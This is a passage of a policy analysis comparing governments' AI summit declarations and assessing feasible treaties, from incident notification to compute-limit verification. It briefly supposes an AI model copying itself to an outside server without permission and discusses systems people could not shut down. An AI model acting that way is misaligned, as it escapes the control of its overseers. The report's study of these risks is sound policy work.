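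India's case is similar but less certain, because the February draft in the Council of the EU's files is labelled "revised" and India may have started with a stronger draft.

The host country does not fully determine which risks a declaration names. The French summit named neither CBRN nor cyber misuse, but fifteen months later, when France chaired the G7 in 2026, digital ministers meeting in Paris named both. The G7 is a much smaller group of allies, and Anthropic's Mythos model had just given ministers a new reason to worry about cyberattacks.

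The intended reader also influences how detailed a text is. In three cases, the same governments produced a detailed text for specialists and a much vaguer one for leaders or foreign governments within a few weeks.

| Governments | Text for specialists | More general text | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 parties to the Seoul leaders' declaration | Ministers' statement: CBRN 3, loss of control 3 | Leaders' declaration: 0 and 0 | One day |
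| G7, 2026 | Digital ministers: CBRN 2, cyber 2 | Leaders' growth statement: 0 and 1 | About three weeks |
| China, 2025 | Framework 2.0: CBRN 3, loss of control 3 | Action Plan: 0 and 0 | Under two months |

These pairs are the best comparisons available because the governments are nearly the same in each. All 11 parties to the leaders' declaration in Seoul also endorsed the ministers' statement, so disagreement about the danger cannot explain why the leaders' declaration omits biological weapons. They were left out because it was a different kind of document. The Bletchley declaration is the main exception, since it was written for the general public but covered severe risks, which the host had made the focus of the meeting.

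The change of American administration matters more for bias than for the severe risks. Four of the five civilian texts that the Biden administration supported score 2 or 3 on bias and rights, while no text that the Trump administration has endorsed scores above 1. But Trump's officials accepted a G7 text that scores 2 on CBRN and cyber misuse as recently as May 2026. Siddiqui and colleagues note that his administration avoids the word "safety" but still supports export controls, American influence over technical standards and limited talks with China. The United States cannot be responsible for omissions from the BRICS statement, because it had no part in writing it.

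Developing countries' priorities explain why topics were added to the texts better than why others were dropped. Access, jobs and concentration are all prominent in the BRICS statement. But several developing countries had recognised the severe risks in Seoul, and the New Delhi declaration omits even the warnings about bias and disinformation that the BRICS governments had included in their own statement.

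### Did the discussion move elsewhere?

The dates mostly count against the idea that governments stopped writing about severe risks in declarations because they had found better places to discuss them, such as expert panels and private talks. The US–China talks in Geneva took place in the same month as the strongest summit text, and the Paris, BRICS and New Delhi texts all date from the two-year gap before the presidents agreed to restart the talks.

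Expert channels stayed open, but they were not a replacement, because they were already active before the declarations changed. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. The UN's scientific panel is newer, and according to the Associated Press, its Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert, and its Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics.

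Severe risks returned to private conversations in 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss loss of control. All three work for American policy organisations. They presented at two forums and met Chinese researchers, officials and industry representatives, and Kelly explained a method from intelligence work for spotting early signs that people are losing control of a system. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. Their optimism is not surprising, since they had gone to argue for such dialogue, but a Chinese university and a Beijing forum did give them a platform.

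American media reported three AI topics for the presidents' meeting the following month: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and non-state actors' misuse of open-source tools. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, notes that neither government officially confirmed the list. If the list is accurate, the presidents planned to discuss at least two subjects that their joint September passage did not mention.

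However, private talks may not produce shared wording. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent as wanting to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them worldwide. A Chinese official could agree with every item on an American list of dangers and still refuse to endorse it on those terms.

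### What "human control" means

More governments accept human control or oversight of AI than accept any specific account of what happens without it. At Bletchley, the United States, the EU, China and India recognised that "appropriate human oversight" needed attention. In Rio, Russia joined China and India in calling for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". No government at the UN objected to "human oversight" in 2024. The New Delhi declaration is again the exception, with no reference to either control or oversight.

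The governments were not all promising the same thing. Three invented incidents make the differences easier to see:

- Software cuts off a woman's benefits and no official will review the decision.
- An AI model copies itself to an outside server without permission.
- A president orders a nuclear strike because an AI warning system, which nobody checked, has wrongly reported an attack.

| Text | What people are supposed to keep | Benefits decision | Self-copying model | Mistaken nuclear strike |
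|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution 78/265 | The chance to review or challenge an automated decision | breach | not addressed | outside its scope |
| BRICS statement | Ultimate authority over AI | breach | breach | outside its scope |
| Seoul ministers' statement | The ability to supervise and restrain a model | not addressed | breach | outside its scope |
| Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | outside its scope | outside its scope | no breach |
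| Mexico's UN resolution | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems | outside its scope | outside its scope | breach |

No two texts give the same set of answers. The mistaken strike is the clearest example, because a person made the decision, as Biden and Xi said a person should.

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up authority over a system with the ability to control it. A factory manager may have full authority over a machine and still be unable to switch it off. The BRICS leaders wrote about authority, while the Seoul ministers wrote about ability, asking for safeguards such as "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". Kelly and colleagues also mean ability when they describe loss of control as AI becoming too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct reliably. A government can insist on human authority without having considered whether anyone could exercise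 it over a system that resisted.

It is also unclear which humans should have control. For a benefits claimant, it matters that an official can overrule the software. Xi Jinping's phrase could cover both engineers and the state. The two can conflict, for instance if a government orders engineers to keep running a system they want to shut down.

Even careful readers sometimes overstate these texts. Siddiqui and colleagues summarise the Bletchley Declaration as acknowledging catastrophic harm from misuse or "loss of control", although the declaration refers only to "issues of control". Bucknall and colleagues describe the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi as an agreement that also keeps AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the quoted commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

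## What kinds of treaty the record makes feasible

Governments can endorse the same phrase about human control while each keeps its own reading of it. Treaty parties have less freedom to do this because other parties can accuse them of breaking the treaty, so governments are slower to join. The New Delhi declaration has 92 endorsers. The Council of Europe's binding AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it.

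A binding agreement can be modest, though. An American president can commit the country through an executive agreement, which doesn't need the two-thirds Senate vote that a formal treaty does. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 through one such agreement, a short memorandum. An agreement's requirements are usually a bigger obstacle than its legal form.

### Depth and breadth

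States keep most of their treaty commitments, although other states rarely punish violations. Some scholars concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued instead that governments comply mostly because they choose treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

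"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures a treaty's depth by how far states must "depart from what they would have done in its absence". In its model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them. Each gains if both comply, but gains more in the short run if it alone cheats, and deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than the benefit of complying. The deterrent is the threat that the other country will raise its own tariffs again. Threatening to do so for two rounds is enough to support a 5% cut, but even threatening to do so forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements need stronger penalties in arms control as well as trade.

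Cold War arms control mostly fits this pattern. Downs and colleagues point out that the SALT II agreement of 1979 would have let the two sides' nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The later START treaty cut warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaty.

It is less certain that broad agreements are shallower. The 1996 article raises the possibility that states must choose between many members and deep commitments, but its answer is "We do not know." *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* later found that the world trade system increased trade most when it had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as more countries joined. But Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off depends on assuming that every member must adopt the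 same policy. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, found that states can also avoid the trade-off by starting with a few members and admitting others in sequence.

Gilligan's exception matters for AI because only a few countries host frontier developers. A treaty could put heavy duties on those countries, such as the United States, and light ones on the rest, such as Costa Rica.

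### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI systems is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine, but not China, Russia or India. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May 2026, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including at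 least three from members.

The convention is shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure, at least for its only ratifier. Each party may choose how to deal with private companies. The EU declared that it would use its AI Act, which it had adopted three months before signing the convention. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures", which leaves it wide discretion.

Bias and violations of human rights are among the risks on which the rival blocs agree most clearly, yet only one side has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on them. The treaty's references to democracy probably deterred China, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. Agreement on a risk is therefore a weak predictor of who will join a treaty about it.

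### Four tests for a proposed treaty

A proposal is more feasible if it does well on four questions:

- Naming: have the states it needs already named the risk?
- Cost: could they comply without giving up something they want to do?
- Checking: could other parties find out if they broke the rules?
- Access: does the proposal avoid the dispute over who gets advanced chips, models and know-how?

These tests show whether a treaty is feasible, not whether it is valuable, because a treaty that achieves nothing can also require little of its parties. The exception is an agreement to prevent misunderstandings, which requires little but still makes the parties safer. For example, two captains who agree to pass on the right give up very little, and both are much less likely to collide.

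| Proposal | Naming | Cost of complying | Checking | Access dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear use | US and China yes, Russia no | Low | Very hard | Avoided |
| Notification of AI incidents | "Incidents" accepted, without a definition | Low | Partial | Mostly avoided |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | All main parties except Russia | Moderate, but high for open models | Good for released models | Hard to avoid |
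| Limits on autonomous weapons | Yes at the UN, over US and Russian opposition | High | Hard | Mostly avoided |
| Red lines or a halt to superintelligence | Only in part | Very high | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Unavoidable |

### A binding rule on nuclear decisions

The simplest treaty would turn the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping into an obligation that a person make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side already wanted that restraint for its own reasons, so neither would give up much by making it binding. Russia, Britain and France could join later.

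Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a British think tank, saw the statement as proof that major powers could agree on the subject. Messmer (2026) suggested that Trump and Xi reaffirm the statement and perhaps go further, partly to help the Non-Proliferation Treaty review then under way in New York.

Compliance would be almost impossible to check, since no nuclear power will let a rival inspect its launch procedures. This matters less than usual because a leader gains little by secretly handing the launch decision to a machine. The bigger weakness is that the rule would not prevent a launch based on a false warning from an AI system. Mexico's UN resolution covers warning systems too, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. A binding rule would still be harder for a later government to drop quietly, and officials who opposed automation could cite it.

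### Notification of AI incidents

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 has no published rules. A treaty could supply them, in an invented clause such as this:

"Each party shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operated from its territory has, without its operator's intention, entered or disrupted a computer network in the other's territory."

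Only the United States and China need to accept the invented clause at first. They have to agree that a system may do something its operator did not intend, but not on whether AI could escape human control for good. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who regard cybersecurity as a shared vulnerability on which the two could cooperate. Both countries have accepted the word "incident", but they could disagree about what it covers. If an American model found flaws in software that Chinese banks use, Beijing might consider that an incident, while Washington would call it research. The clause avoids this dispute because it covers only actual intrusions.

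Each government would need a duty office and a law that makes companies report accidents quickly, which it has good reason to want anyway. The larger drawback is embarrassment, which could tempt a government to hide an accident, much as a country in the tariff model is tempted to cheat. But if the other side later discovers the accident, it will be less likely to believe that government's next explanation, and the channel is useful only if both sides believe what they hear through it. The agreement therefore needs less outside enforcement than a tariff treaty.

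Compliance could be checked only in part. The target of an intrusion may notice it and trace it to an American or Chinese system. If no report has arrived by then, the target's government has grounds to suspect a breach, although the other side could dispute when it "learned" of the accident. An intrusion that nobody notices can't be checked. A government could also report a deliberate attack as an accident. The treaty might require it to hand over records of what the system did, but those records could reveal what an unreleased model is capable of. Checking would work best when the target has noticed the intrusion and is deciding how to respond, which is also when it matters most.

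A notice need not give access to a model or a chip, or to the details of how either works. The target may ask which flaw the system used so that it can repair the flaw. That information would be useful, but it is far less than the access to Anthropic's Mythos model that a Chinese think tank requested. States could agree to the clause without settling anything about export controls.

Notification does best on the four tests taken together, and it has the closest precedents:

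| Agreement | Date | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, US and Soviet Union | Signed 20 June 1963 | A permanent teleprinter link, with each side responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader |
| Accident Measures Agreement, US and Soviet Union | Signed 30 September 1971 | Immediate notice of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, US and Soviet Union | Signed 25 May 1972 | Ships keep clear of each other and don't simulate attacks; yearly reviews |
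| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Opened 26 September 1986 | Prompt notice to states that a cross-border release of radiation might affect |

None of these limited what anyone could build. The Incidents at Sea agreement worked without inspectors because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. Its yearly reviews may be the part most worth copying. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have never met in person will find it harder to trust an urgent message from the other side.

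### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, bans parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. In 2004 the UN Security Council, with American, Chinese and Russian support, also required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Russia hasn't named CBRN misuse in any of the AI declarations compared here, but it accepts the underlying rule. These rules lack a duty concerning AI models that could help someone make such a weapon.

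Such a duty would be a relatively small burden for a company that runs its model on its own servers, since several American developers already block dangerous requests. It would be a much larger burden for developers of open models, who might have to withhold a model altogether because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open and that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration also encourages open models.

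*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making bioweapons. Outsiders could run that test because they could use the model. A treaty on released models would therefore be unusually easy to check, and easiest for open models, but outsiders cannot run such tests on a model that a company keeps to itself.

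A first agreement could require testing before release and leave each government to decide what to do with the results. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) considers testing for extreme risks the best place to start. He reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results of Shanghai AI Lab's own evaluations as similar to Anthropic's. Singer would have the United States and China compare how they organise red teams, but not share the biological knowledge they put into models or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

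Some protections do not involve AI models. Singer mentions better physical security at biological laboratories, which governments would have to adopt worldwide. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could also screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures avoid the dispute over open models and would also help against terrorists who do not use AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of a treaty without verification. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Testing released models would at least give an AI treaty a way to check compliance.

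### Limits on autonomous weapons

In Geneva in November 2026, the main military powers all accepted that a possible agreement on autonomous weapons is a proper subject for talks. Reaching one is difficult because it would restrict weapons that armies are already starting to use. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since a drone that needs an operator's approval before attacking may differ from one that doesn't only in its software, which its owner could change within hours of an inspection.

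Most countries could adopt a ban without the great powers, but it would be hardest to keep when a neighbour that ignores it looks threatening. Campaigners cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which made landmines much less acceptable even though the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty because they feared Russia.

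It is much easier to agree on a ban on weapons nobody depends on yet. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army relied on them, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. The closest equivalent might be a rule that bans small autonomous weapons designed only to hunt people but exempts defensive systems that shoot down missiles. Such a rule will soon be harder to agree on, as armies come to rely on these weapons.

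### The case for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree on binding prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, don't insist on particular red lines, but their examples include AI systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation and systems that nobody could shut down.

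The organisers argue that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" among states. Rival governments disagree about much else, but none wants an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody controls, and such disasters would cross borders. The organisers point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War without trusting each other. They want a future treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, checks that outsiders can audit and an independent body to oversee it. They warn that each year of delay makes it harder to act.

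The argument about shared interest is strong. In the tariff model a country gains by cheating, but a government that secretly built a system it couldn't control would be among its victims. If leaders believed this, a ban on such systems would be closer to the captains' agreement about passing on the right, and would need much less enforcement than other treaties of its depth.

The declarations show that governments have not yet agreed to what the call asks for. Of its examples, the rule on nuclear decisions is closest to being agreed. But the organisers overstate that agreement when they say the United States and China have already accepted a ban that also covers "critical command-and-control decisions". A rule against self-replication has much less support. The Seoul ministers named the risk, but neither China nor Russia has done so in a joint text, although leading Chinese scientists have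 called for a red line on it.

The organisers also report that six workshops in five countries independently produced the same six areas of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control. This is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than most officials to want red lines. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse the first ones at the New Delhi summit, but none were endorsed there. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the call asks for.

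### Draft treaties to halt superintelligence

Several groups have drafted agreements that would stop companies from training the most capable models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying such rules. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on risks to human survival. Four of the proposals limit computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

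The strictest draft, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors chips in any cluster larger than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A draft by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁵. Drafts by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than Scher's, and require licences for runs of 10²⁵ or more. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Scher's limit would prohibit training a new model on that scale.

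Supporters would answer that a limit has to be low to work, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs. They would also say that less demanding agreements don't address the main danger. A hotline would help two governments understand an accident, but it wouldn't stop either from building a system nobody could control.

Critics doubt that a deep agreement is possible and fear that seeking one would spoil smaller ones. MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States and China should not aim for "a binding treaty, or even shared norms" in their talks. Singer considers a grand bargain to calm AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable", and would reject any deal that traded chips for Chinese promises on safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls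 and very strong security preserved America's lead. That would suit Washington, but it would encourage China to catch up rather than slow down.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for a deep agreement on a dangerous technology. Governments signed it on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. This trade settled a dispute over access, and an AI treaty might do the same by guaranteeing access to advanced models for countries that agree not to train their own. India, which rejected the nuclear bargain, might well reject this one too, and China is far too strong in AI to agree to rely on other countries' models.

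### Checking limits on computing power

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. For AI, a government's declaration would be correct if the data centres it listed were doing only what the government said, and complete if there were no others. In recent work, researchers are much more hopeful about verifying correctness than completeness.

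Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strongest form of auditing, which adds surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible.

Newer verification methods would intrude less than on-site inspection. A chip that answers a trusted server within a few milliseconds must be fairly close to it, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this way of locating chips as novel and non-invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and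 the outside world, using equipment that doesn't depend on a processor both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the records whether the computing was allowed.

New chips are also fairly easy to track, since a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site or, as a last resort, stop production.

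Finding chips that already exist is harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 or more H100s by their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One program for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

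Comparing these sizes with the draft treaties shows how much the choice of limit matters. The times below assume each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Hidden site | Visible to satellites, if nobody disguises it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | No | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
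| 10,000 | Yes | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ would be fairly easy to verify, because breaking it would take a huge site most of a year. Under a limit of 10²⁴, someone with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could break the treaty in a month. The drafts that would prevent the most are therefore the hardest to verify. Deliberate concealment makes verification harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

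Limits on research would be even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code and data for declared training runs, but acknowledges that they could not stop someone from developing better algorithms in a secret data centre. Those algorithms would make smaller secret sites more useful. Downs and colleagues describe a similar problem with nuclear weapons, where falling costs had begun to weaken the non-proliferation system.

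Detection also achieves little if nobody responds. According to Downs and colleagues, Japan repeatedly broke the naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten's study doesn't cover how to respond to violations, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. For a halt to superintelligence, those may be harder problems than finding the chips.

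### Do declarations predict treaties?

Summit declarations may be a poor guide to which AI treaties are feasible. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when urgent messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Incidents at Sea agreement followed years of dangerous encounters between warships. The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before other states saw a joint draft. On this view, an AI treaty will depend on the next disaster and on what two presidents want, and the wording of summit texts hardly matters.

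The objection is right about timing, since no one could have predicted from the declarations that a single model from Anthropic would help restart the US–China talks in 2026. But treaties often draw on non-binding texts that governments accepted earlier. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, seven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space, and much of it reappeared in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

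Some non-binding declarations have not led to treaties. The organisers of the red lines call cite the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning as a precedent, but governments settled for it after failing to agree on a treaty, adopted it by a divided vote, and have not produced a treaty since. A non-binding text can be a step towards a treaty or a substitute for one, and its wording alone doesn't show which. For AI, the better sign is whether rivals keep naming a risk when the host, the government and the occasion change. They have done so fairly consistently for cyber misuse, but not yet for loss of control.

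The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 shows how a crisis can help turn voluntary guidelines into a binding treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents the year before, and negotiators used them to write a binding convention within five months of the accident. They took until 1994 to agree on a convention about the safety of the reactors themselves, and it relies mainly on governments reviewing each other's reports.
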